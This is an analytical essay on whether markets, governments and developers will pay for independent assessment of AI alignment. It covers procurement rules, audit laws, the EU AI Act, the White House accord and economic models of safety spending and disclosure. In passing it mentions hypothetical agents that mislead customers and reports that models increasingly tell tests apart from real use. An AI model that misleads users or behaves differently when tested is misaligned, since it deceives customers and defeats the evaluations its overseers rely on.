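A certificate earns a price premium if buyers pay more for a certified product than for the same product without it. It serves as a pass mark if buyers refuse to consider products that lack it. As with SOC 2 reports, the number of certificates vendors buy can't be used to tell which is happening.

Suppose a vendor bids for 20 contracts a year, wins a quarter of those it can enter and makes $50,000 on each. If four of the 20 customers start to require a certificate, a vendor without one can expect to lose one contract a year. It should therefore pay up to $50,000 a year for the certificate, even if no customer would pay more for a certified agent. Once every rival has the certificate too, it no longer gives any vendor an advantage, but a vendor that dropped it would be shut out of the contracts that require it.

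Whether buyers require a minimum score or pay more for higher scores matters more for alignment scores than for security reports, because a score can keep rising. If buyers require at least 85 for honesty and then choose on price, a developer at 84 has a strong reason to improve, but one at 86 has almost none. Both would have a reason to improve if buyers paid more for higher scores. A minimum score could still remove the worst agents from the market, which may be most of what a bank's customers need.

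There is no good public evidence that business buyers pay more for certified AI. Measuring the difference would require comparing the prices of similar agents with and without a certificate, but vendors usually negotiate corporate prices in private. The companies that bought AIUC-1 certificates cited security, reliability and insurance as reasons, and haven't published what happened to their prices.

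### Companies that chose cheaper Chinese models

Companies' reasons for choosing a model are easier to find. According to a joint report published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. Anyone can download open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own computers. The chairmen of both committees consider the adoption of these Chinese models a threat to national security.

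Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). When Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar opened an investigation into national security risks in April, their letter quoted Airbnb's public explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

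Other companies gave similar reasons. 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report, describes how DoorDash moved simpler work to a model from Moonshot AI and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Its founder said this saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many of its main tasks. The head of Siemens saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open-source AI to train some of its specialised models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

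None of these explanations involves values. With savings this large, a certificate would have to prevent very large losses to change the decision. If a cheaper model saves a company $1 million a year, and a certified alternative lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point and saves $15,000 on checks, the company should pay for the alternative only if an incident would cost it more than $98.5 million.

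Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), goes too far in concluding that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. So Airbnb did guard against a leak, which could lose it customers and lead to lawsuits. It had much less reason to pay for reducing national dependence on Chinese technology, since most of that benefit would go to others.

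These purchases also don't isolate demand for alignment, because the models differed in price, speed and how easily a company could adapt them, and the official warnings were mostly about China and security. A company might reasonably decide that a model's values hardly matter for summarising support calls. DoorDash's continued use of Fable shows that it will pay more for a better model on difficult work, but it said it chose Fable because the work was difficult, and Fable's alignment score may not have affected the choice.

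Some buyers couldn't have paid more for a model they preferred because they didn't know which one they were getting. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least let buyers compare.

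### The Digital Trust Council's case for certification

The Digital Trust Council, which advocates independent certification, argues that buyers don't reward trustworthy AI because they can't recognise it. In its July 2026 paper, Papakonstantinou and colleagues blame three failures that reinforce each other: market participants can't tell trustworthy systems from imitations, evaluators test models instead of their effects on people, and most measurements cover harm rather than benefit. They call the result a market for lemons, in which companies have little commercial reason to do more than the law requires.

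The paper's comparison of ten governance instruments supports part of this. Its table rates them on seven criteria, although the text describes eight, and one is whether an instrument gives the market a usable signal. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label is rated strong on this criterion. The EU AI Act, Canada's government assessment tool and IEEE CertifAIEd are rated partial, and the other six get no credit. That seems harsh for ISO/IEC 42001, one of the six, since Microsoft accepts certificates for it from its AI suppliers. The ratings don't measure whether any buyer paid more because of an instrument.

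For evidence about money, the paper cites a 2026 survey by Nixon and Vromen of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought their own firm had expertise in the subject and 14% rated its ability to assess related risks as good. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 73% would be about 12 percentage points. Investors who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to answer. The result fits the Council's claim that investors can't judge what they say they value, but investors' belief that responsible companies do better is only indirect evidence that customers pay those companies more.

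The Council proposes an independent certificate with several levels. The lowest would rely largely on evidence responsible companies already produce, and the higher ones would require stronger proof that a system benefits people. The certifier would examine systems in use, publish comparable results and have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The Council answers the objection that companies can't yet measure all this by arguing that developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which someone needs to standardise and verify. It responds to critics who would prefer regulation that the law should set the minimum, while certification gives buyers something to use before the law catches up.

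The paper also raises the most important objection here, that buyers may not care about alignment. It says that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. In response, it proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investors' checks, companies' risk procedures, insurance prices and regulation.

This answer might work, but it changes the argument. The paper's starting premise is that buyers would reward trustworthy AI if they could recognise it, but its final proposal relies on institutions to make the certificate matter, in effect as a pass mark with some support from insurers. A certificate can help buyers tell good systems from bad, but it can't make them value the difference. If banks valued a safe agent at only 5 more than an unsafe one, a certificate that cost 10 wouldn't be worth its price, even if it were always accurate.

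### What older certificates earned

The Council points to LEED, a rating system for green buildings, as an example of a certificate that people understand and act on. There is good evidence that green ratings can raise prices. Eichholtz, Kok and Quigley (2010), in *Doing Well by Doing Good?*, compared American office buildings that had a LEED or Energy Star rating with similar buildings nearby. Rents per square foot were about 3% higher in the rated buildings, and sale prices about 16% higher.

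ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, seems to work more like a minimum requirement for suppliers. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and their sales and employment grew faster. This could be because some customers insist on the standard, even if they don't pay higher prices. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching companies on their records can't fully rule out that explanation.

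Neither result applies easily to alignment. A tenant in an efficient building may get lower energy bills and can advertise a greener office, so it receives part of the benefit itself. A bank that pays more for an honest agent may lose overdraft income, while its customers get the savings. The tenant can also check an energy rating against its bills, but the bank may never discover most of the conversations in which its agent misled someone.

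A building's insulation and heating also last for years, which gives an owner time to recover the cost of a rating. A developer may replace the model inside a bank's agent within months. If each replacement requires a new $30,000 assessment and the vendor splits the cost among ten customers, two replacements a year would add $6,000 to each customer's annual cost, or 30% of the $20,000 that the lower risk was worth to the bank.

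## Governments as buyers and rule-makers

A government can create demand for AI assessments even when private buyers wouldn't pay for them. It can set conditions for the AI it buys, or require developers and vendors to have their systems assessed. The United States has already put values into its purchasing rules.

### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users prompt them or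 can readily see them.

Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which the White House budget office issued in December, tells agencies to require compliance with both of its Unbiased AI Principles in every new contract for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

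A vendor must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report output that violates the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more reassurance can request the vendor's own bias test results and its benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

Scores count only as optional evidence. Vought sets no pass mark, names no benchmark and doesn't require an outside tester. But an agency may use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if it lists them among its criteria, so a good score could help a vendor win a contract.

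Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The first objection is fair, but the second is slightly overstated, because agencies are supposed to add the new terms to existing contracts before extending them. They need to do this only where "practicable", however, which gives a reluctant agency plenty of room to avoid doing so.

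### A contract clause without a pass mark

In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the principles into a standard contract clause. A contractor must test its system for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, recheck compliance every year, and hand over summary results on request. It must also give advance written notice of major changes to the model that could affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. (Microsoft's list of changes that suppliers must report doesn't include replacing the model.)

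If the contractor doesn't correct a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend features, record the failure against the contractor or end the contract. So a supplier's income depends partly on its model's values, which is unusual for a public contract. But the clause sets no minimum score. The Department of Energy tells its staff to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but it requires tests and a reduction plan for bias.

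The clause recommends "prompt-pair" tests where feasible, in which a tester makes the same request twice and changes only the political side. Suppose a contractor requests 200 pairs of campaign speeches, with one speech in each pair for each of two parties. The model writes both speeches in 176 pairs and neither in six. It writes only the first party's speech in 14 pairs and only the second party's in four. A model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, so this one probably favours the first party. But it treated the parties alike in 182 of the 200 pairs. The clause doesn't define how large a bias must be to count as "systematic", so the department and the contractor could reach opposite conclusions from these figures.

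The two principles can also conflict. If one party's politicians make more false claims about a subject, a truthful model will contradict that party more often. A tester who only counted contradictions would mark the model as biased.

The contractor must correct bias and maintain the required documents at no additional cost to the department. The contractor can include the expense in its bid, but the clause offers no bonus for a more neutral model. The clause also creates little work for certifiers, since the contractor can run the tests itself. But it may spread testing beyond the department's direct suppliers, because contractors must put a similar clause in their subcontracts.

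### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a developer may limit what the government does with its model. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier make such decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

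On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. As a result, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies while the cases continued, but was excluded from Defense Department contracts.

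In May, the White House considered an executive order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In September, Amodei and other executives signed a White House accord on outside audits, but its commitments don't settle who decides what a model may do for the military.

The dispute complicates the case for selling alignment certificates, because a very large buyer treated a developer's values as a defect and the developer lost business by keeping them.

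### Whose values a certificate measures

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 lawful requests to track named citizens by combining their location and purchase records, and the model refuses 90. The model would score 90 under a standard written to protect privacy and 10 under one that rewards carrying out every lawful instruction. Both scores are accurate, and further testing won't bring them closer together. Their average, 50, is no use to a government buying under either standard.

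This problem is harder than choosing weights. Buyers who disagree only about weights can each recalculate the total from the same sub-scores, but here one buyer would pay more for a model that refuses and the other for one that complies.

The Certification Working Group wanted governments to settle the objectives before anyone certified AI systems. But different parts of one government may choose different objectives, and another government may disagree with all of them. Vought lets agencies ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with any other government's rules. A developer that changed its model to comply with European or Californian law might therefore have to explain the change to an American agency, and the agency could judge the model less favorably because of it.

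A certificate marked only "aligned" would hide these disagreements. A useful one would name the standard and its author, and report the results separately for each behaviour. The privacy advocate and the defence official could then read the same results and make different decisions. Some values are less controversial. A bank, an army and a civil-liberties group would all object to a model that breaks into computers without permission, so a certificate limited to such behaviour could have a wider market, though it wouldn't help buyers with the disputed cases.

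Certificates based on a government's definition also carry political risk. If a new administration rewrites the neutrality principle, a developer may have paid for a certificate its main customer no longer wants.

### State laws on outside audits

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that prepare for outside audits of frontier models, the most capable ones. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them. (The coalition campaigns for such rules, and its staff commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.)

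Illinois is the only one of the three that already requires audits. Under SB 315, frontier developers must have an independent audit every year. They must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. The law has rules on who can see the audit results and what developers must publish, so buyers may eventually read some of the findings.

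California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study licensing for independent verification organizations. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

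A state register could fix a weakness in private schemes such as AIUC-1, where the scheme's owner approves its auditors. But it wouldn't make auditors examine a model's values. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a developer follows its plan for preventing catastrophes without checking whether the developer's model tells a bank's customer about a cheaper loan.

### What the EU AI Act requires now

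The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a "high-risk" AI system. The provider has to show that the system meets rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Answering questions about fees wouldn't make the bank's agent high-risk, but judging whether a customer is creditworthy enough for an overdraft probably would.

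Even then, the vendor would assess its own system, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check. In ISO/IEC terms, most of these assessments would produce a supplier's declaration, not a certificate. Authorities can demand the technical file, but the public sees only an entry in an EU database.

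The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But developers send the resulting safety reports to the Commission, so a bank wouldn't normally see them.

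### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its full title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and to have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will then review the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

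Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that developers' controls should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and prevent them from hacking. But the auditor's task is to judge the controls, not the model's alignment. If a developer reliably detects that its model misleads users in 3% of difficult conversations, an auditor might correctly report that the monitoring works, although a buyer would care more about how often the model misleads users.

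*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will check. An experienced auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, but a company could also hire an auditor that accepts weak ones.

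The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing any of its dates. When the companies signed, House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, while Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent. The commitments name only the company's own board committee as a reader of the audit report, so customers may learn little more than that an audit took place.

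The federal government also tests models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The center expanded its agreements with developers in May. NIST (2026) says developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials can study capabilities relevant to national security, and that some tests can take place in classified settings. These tests may be more thorough than a commercial audit, but buyers such as banks can't use results that are kept secret. In August, the White House also refused to publish a model evaluation framework that it had reviewed with several developers, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

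| Measure | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Who sees the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department clause | Accuracy and political neutrality | The contractor | The department, on request | In use since May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety practices for catastrophic risks | Outside auditor | Depends on the law's access and publication rules | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules | Risk management, data, oversight, accuracy and security | Usually the provider | Authorities, with a summary for the public | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
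| EU rules for the most powerful models | Large-scale risks | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | The Commission | In force |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Auditor hired by the developer | The developer's board committee | Voluntary, with hiring due by 31 December |
| NIST agreements | Capabilities relevant to national security | Government staff | Government and the developer | Voluntary |

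### How a mandate can create a market

The argument for mandates is that a developer that can't legally sell a model without an audit will buy the audit even if no customer cares about the result. A mandate can also address losses that buyers have no reason to prevent, such as those of the bank's overdraft customers.

The first customers would also pay for the specialists, secure computers and experience with developers' internal systems that an evaluator needs before it can examine a frontier model. Once mandatory audits have covered these costs, an extra test of honesty might be cheap enough to sell to a bank or its vendor. The accord covers only six developers, so this market may remain small unless lawmakers extend the accord to companies that build products on those developers' models.

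Governments can also make a label useful without requiring it. The US Commerce Department's NTIA argued in *Market Development* (2024) that certification by public or private bodies could help a market for trustworthy AI grow. It pointed to Energy Star, the government-run efficiency label that about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers use, but acknowledged that certifiers struggle to gain enough legitimacy and credibility. Energy use is also much easier to define than alignment, because people with different values still agree on what a kilowatt-hour is.

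### How a mandate can produce minimum compliance

A mandate that accepts both strict and lenient audits creates demand for lenient ones, because a developer that needs an audit only to satisfy the law has reason to buy the cheapest one allowed. Suppose a strict audit costs $2 million and finds problems that cost another $5 million to fix, while a lenient audit costs $1 million and finds nothing. The lenient audit saves the developer $6 million. If the repairs would lower the chance of an incident by ten percentage points, and an incident would cost the developer $50 million, the repairs are worth only $5 million to it. The developer will choose the lenient audit, even if the same incident would cost other people $500 million.

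The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, supports outside assessment of AI in principle, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The centre's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The centre says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report. Some or all of the other 373 may have been exempt, because an employer has to publish an audit only if its software counts as a covered tool. Employers largely decide that for themselves, so an outsider can't easily tell an exempt employer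 from one that ignored the law.

Legal protection for certified companies could also backfire. The NTIA suggested that certification might provide the basis for liability "safe harbors", which protect companies from some lawsuits, to encourage participation. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance each year of causing customers $10 million in losses, and the vendor must compensate them in full. Certification lowers the chance to 3% but frees the vendor from liability. The vendor's expected annual liability falls from $400,000 to nothing, while the customers' expected uncompensated loss rises from nothing to $300,000. The vendor would want the certificate, but its customers would be worse off even though the agent is safer. A rule that gave certified vendors a limited discount on damages would avoid much of this problem.

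Regulators may not know what to require. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. A law that specifies one benchmark could force developers to pay for an obsolete test in two years, while a law that only requires "an audit" lets the developer and its auditor decide how thorough the audit will be.

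Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They want audits to cover the models developers use internally as well as the products they sell. A government could require a particular level and let a technical body update the tests. It could also make auditors publish a short list of failures in a common format so that buyers could compare results.

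The evidence so far that governments can make companies buy audits is stronger than the evidence that those audits will improve a model's values. The New York law shows that a mandate may achieve little when companies can decide it doesn't apply to them. Illinois has avoided part of that problem by requiring annual audits of a small, identifiable group of developers, but its law concentrates on catastrophic risks. If lawmakers also want companies to pay for evidence that their models are honest in everyday use, they will have to include honesty in the audit criteria.

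## What model developers gain from paying to be evaluated

The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Until then, American developers mostly choose whether to hire an outside evaluator, and they will pay for one only if they expect to gain more than they lose.

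### The possible gains

The best-supported gain is finding faults before customers do. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers identified safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. This shows that outside testing can be useful, but not how much developers would pay for it, because the testers worked for governments.

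The evidence that evaluations increase sales is weaker. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to win more business from companies and governments. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI certification could spread through purchasing requirements, as security reports did. Microsoft's rules for AI suppliers make that plausible, but no developer is publicly known to have won a contract because an outsider examined its model's values.

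An audit could also help a developer in court by showing that it took reasonable care. Cooley adds that it could reduce the risk of inquiries from regulators. Both benefits depend on what the auditor finds. Suppose a clean report would save a developer $2 million in expected legal costs and a bad one would add $6 million. On legal grounds alone, the developer should commission the audit only if it thinks the chance of a clean report is above 75%.

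Cheaper insurance gives vendors a stronger reason to pay for evaluation than it gives developers. In an early link between insurance and testing, American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee and later became Underwriters Laboratories (Dranove and Jin, 2010, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*). Those insurers had many fires to learn from, whereas Brundage and colleagues think the risks of developing frontier models are too uncertain to price, so they expect insurance to mostly cover the everyday use of AI systems. They also mention growing interest in AI risks among investors, but don't show that audited developers raise money more cheaply.

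A developer that starts voluntary audits early may influence what the law eventually requires, since legislators often copy existing practice. Developers might also hope that these audits would prevent stricter laws, but Illinois passed its law anyway, and *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license independent verification organisations.

Some of the benefit of an audit also goes to competitors. Brundage and colleagues note that after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. A careful AI developer's audit would help protect the whole industry's reputation, but the developer could still be hurt by a rival's disaster.

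### The possible costs

The fee is probably the smallest burden of being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a moderately thorough audit would cost around $1 million or more. For any developer large enough to be covered by the Illinois law, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Delaying a release could cost much more. If a new model would earn $2 billion a year, a three-week delay would postpone about $115 million of revenue, and some customers may sign with a rival in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' own safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early so that it ships on time. An outside auditor would presumably face the same pressure. The developer could schedule the audit after release, but customers might then find the faults first.

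A thorough auditor also needs to see a developer's secrets. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, and an auditor with several clients could leak information from one to another, even by accident. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in commercial decisions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that no customer used.

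A developer may worry most about the written findings. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators, or evidence in a lawsuit, if it records unresolved risks or gaps between policy and practice. The Illinois law makes this hard to avoid, because a developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and give the report itself to the state. Cooley suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. But a developer usually has to keep a privileged document confidential, so it couldn't show the document to customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for evaluators who work inside a company. It says developers may be more willing to host them if nothing becomes public, but that outsiders then can't judge the review.

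### Tsoy's model of safety spending

A developer's incentives also depend on its customers, which can do some safety work themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

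The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety work to do itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

With the model, a firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of effective safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The constant a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The term b/n^β is the extra cost of accidents that more training would prevent, such as fines and lost reputation. A larger b makes those accidents more expensive, and β determines how quickly more data reduces them.

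Both the provider and the firm contribute data:

n = k + g^ρ.

Here k is the firm's own data and g is the provider's, with the untrained baseline counted as 1. The provider's general data helps every firm at once, but it helps each firm less than that firm's own data does, because ρ is between 0 and 1.

Each firm adds data until one more item would cost as much as it saves. That gives it a target,

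n* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. If the provider has already supplied part of n*, the firm adds only the rest.

### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays for its safety work before it bargains with firms over the use of its model, and the firms don't have to repay that spending. The two sides split the gain from using the model, so the provider gets only part of what its safety work saves.

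Suppose there are 20 firms, each with a target of 12. Each item of data costs 1, ρ is one half (so g^ρ is the square root of g), and the firms pay a flat subscription. The provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, so the provider gets half of any saving through higher fees.

| Provider's data, g | Each firm adds | Cost to all firms | Cost to provider | Total cost | Provider's extra fees | Provider's net gain |
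|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 220 | 0 | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 7 | 140 | 24 | 164 | 40 | 16 |
| 100 | 2 | 40 | 99 | 139 | 90 | −9 |

The industry as a whole does best when the provider spends 100, but the provider chooses to spend 25. Spending the extra 75 would save the firms 100, of which the provider would receive only 50.

In this example, every firm still reaches its target of 12, so the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it. A real vendor might be unable to make up for that underinvestment. It can teach an agent its refund policy, but it may lack the staff or access to change how the underlying model weighs honesty against instructions.

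### Why competition makes firms invest more

A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains much less than the agency does, because the rivals lose those customers. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profit.

In Tsoy's equations, a firm's profit is more sensitive to its costs than joint profit is, by a factor of

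(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the factor is 2.33. Each firm's safety target is then about 53% higher than the level that would maximise joint profit.

More rivals don't necessarily bring more safety, because each new rival also takes some of a firm's sales, and a firm with fewer sales has less to gain from reducing accidents. Tsoy finds that a firm's own target falls as the number of firms grows, while the provider's investment rises because more customers share its benefits.

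He also considers making the provider legally responsible for accidents. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability increases investment, provided training can prevent most of the accidents.

### What happens when firms can't see safety

Tsoy's model covers common, lower-impact errors that become rarer with more training data, such as offensive remarks or unqualified advice. He leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that the AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest. The results come from equations, not data on real companies. The firms in the model respond only to accidents that cost them money, which again leaves out the bank's overdraft customers.

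A more important assumption here is that the firms know how much the provider has invested when they bargain over fees. That's fairly reasonable for common errors, since a firm can run the model a thousand times and count the mistakes, but it often isn't for behaviour in rare situations.

If the firms in the example can't observe the provider's investment, the fee depends on what they believe about g, so the provider can't recover the cost of extra safety work. The provider therefore stays at 1. The firms expect this and add 11 each, which raises the total cost from 164 to 220. This case extends Tsoy's model and is not one of his results.

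A trustworthy certificate would let the provider prove that it had gone to 25. The provider would gain 16, so it would pay at most that much for the certificate. The whole industry would save 56. If the certificate cost 30, the provider wouldn't buy it, even though the provider and the firms would be collectively better off if someone did. The firms could agree to share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

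A false claim would do more damage than silence. If the provider stayed at 1 but persuaded the firms that it had reached 25, each firm would add only 7 and end up with 8 instead of 12. Over time the firms might notice more accidents than they expected, and the provider would lose its reputation. That risk should discourage lies about common errors much more than lies about rare ones.

### How silence could come to look bad

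A certificate may be worth more to a provider if buyers distrust any provider without one. Economists call the argument for this "unravelling". *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces it to several papers, including work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free. If nobody discloses anything, every model sells for 0.5, so every developer with a model above 0.5 gains by proving its quality. The remaining models then have an average quality of 0.25, so developers with models above 0.25 disclose too. This continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can correctly infer that a model is bad if its developer doesn't disclose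 its quality.

If unravelling worked for AI, nobody would need to require audits. But Dranove and Jin conclude from studies of other markets that it often doesn't happen.

One reason some developers stay silent about their models' quality is the cost of disclosure. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay for the quality they expect, and proving quality costs 0.1. A developer at 0.2 nets 0.1 by disclosing. It gets the same by staying silent, because the silent models range from 0 to 0.2 and average 0.1. The bottom fifth of developers therefore stay silent. If disclosure costs 0.3, the bottom 60% stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody discloses. For an AI developer, this cost includes delay and legal risk as well as the fee.

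Another reason is that some developers don't know the quality of their own models. Suppose half the developers have never tested their models, and buyers can't tell which half. Models with no disclosed test result now sell for about 0.41. Every developer that has tested its model and found a quality below 0.41 withholds the result, and buyers can't distinguish it from a developer that never tested.

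The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer can therefore honestly say that it doesn't know how its model will behave. It may also decide not to find out, because test results could be used against it in a lawsuit.

Unravelling also requires buyers to agree on what is better. Where they disagree, as they do about surveillance, a developer's silence wouldn't prove that its model was bad.

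### When a disclosure helps a rival

Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that AI developers have a further reason to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities. A public warning also reveals that the developer may have made progress. A rival that fears falling behind might then speed up its own research, and the developer with the most valuable lead has the most to lose.

Suppose issuing a warning is worth 7 to a developer, before the cost of preparing it. A rival speeds up after half of all warnings. When that happens, an advanced developer loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2, so their average losses per warning are 3 and 1. The advanced developer will issue the warning only if preparing it costs less than 4, and the less advanced one only if it costs less than 6. If preparation costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, advanced developers issue 20% of the warnings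 they could, and less advanced developers issue 30%.

Paying developers more to speak up would produce more warnings, but in Ding's model it can also make a rival more likely to speed up after each warning. Letting developers make some reports confidentially makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public report.

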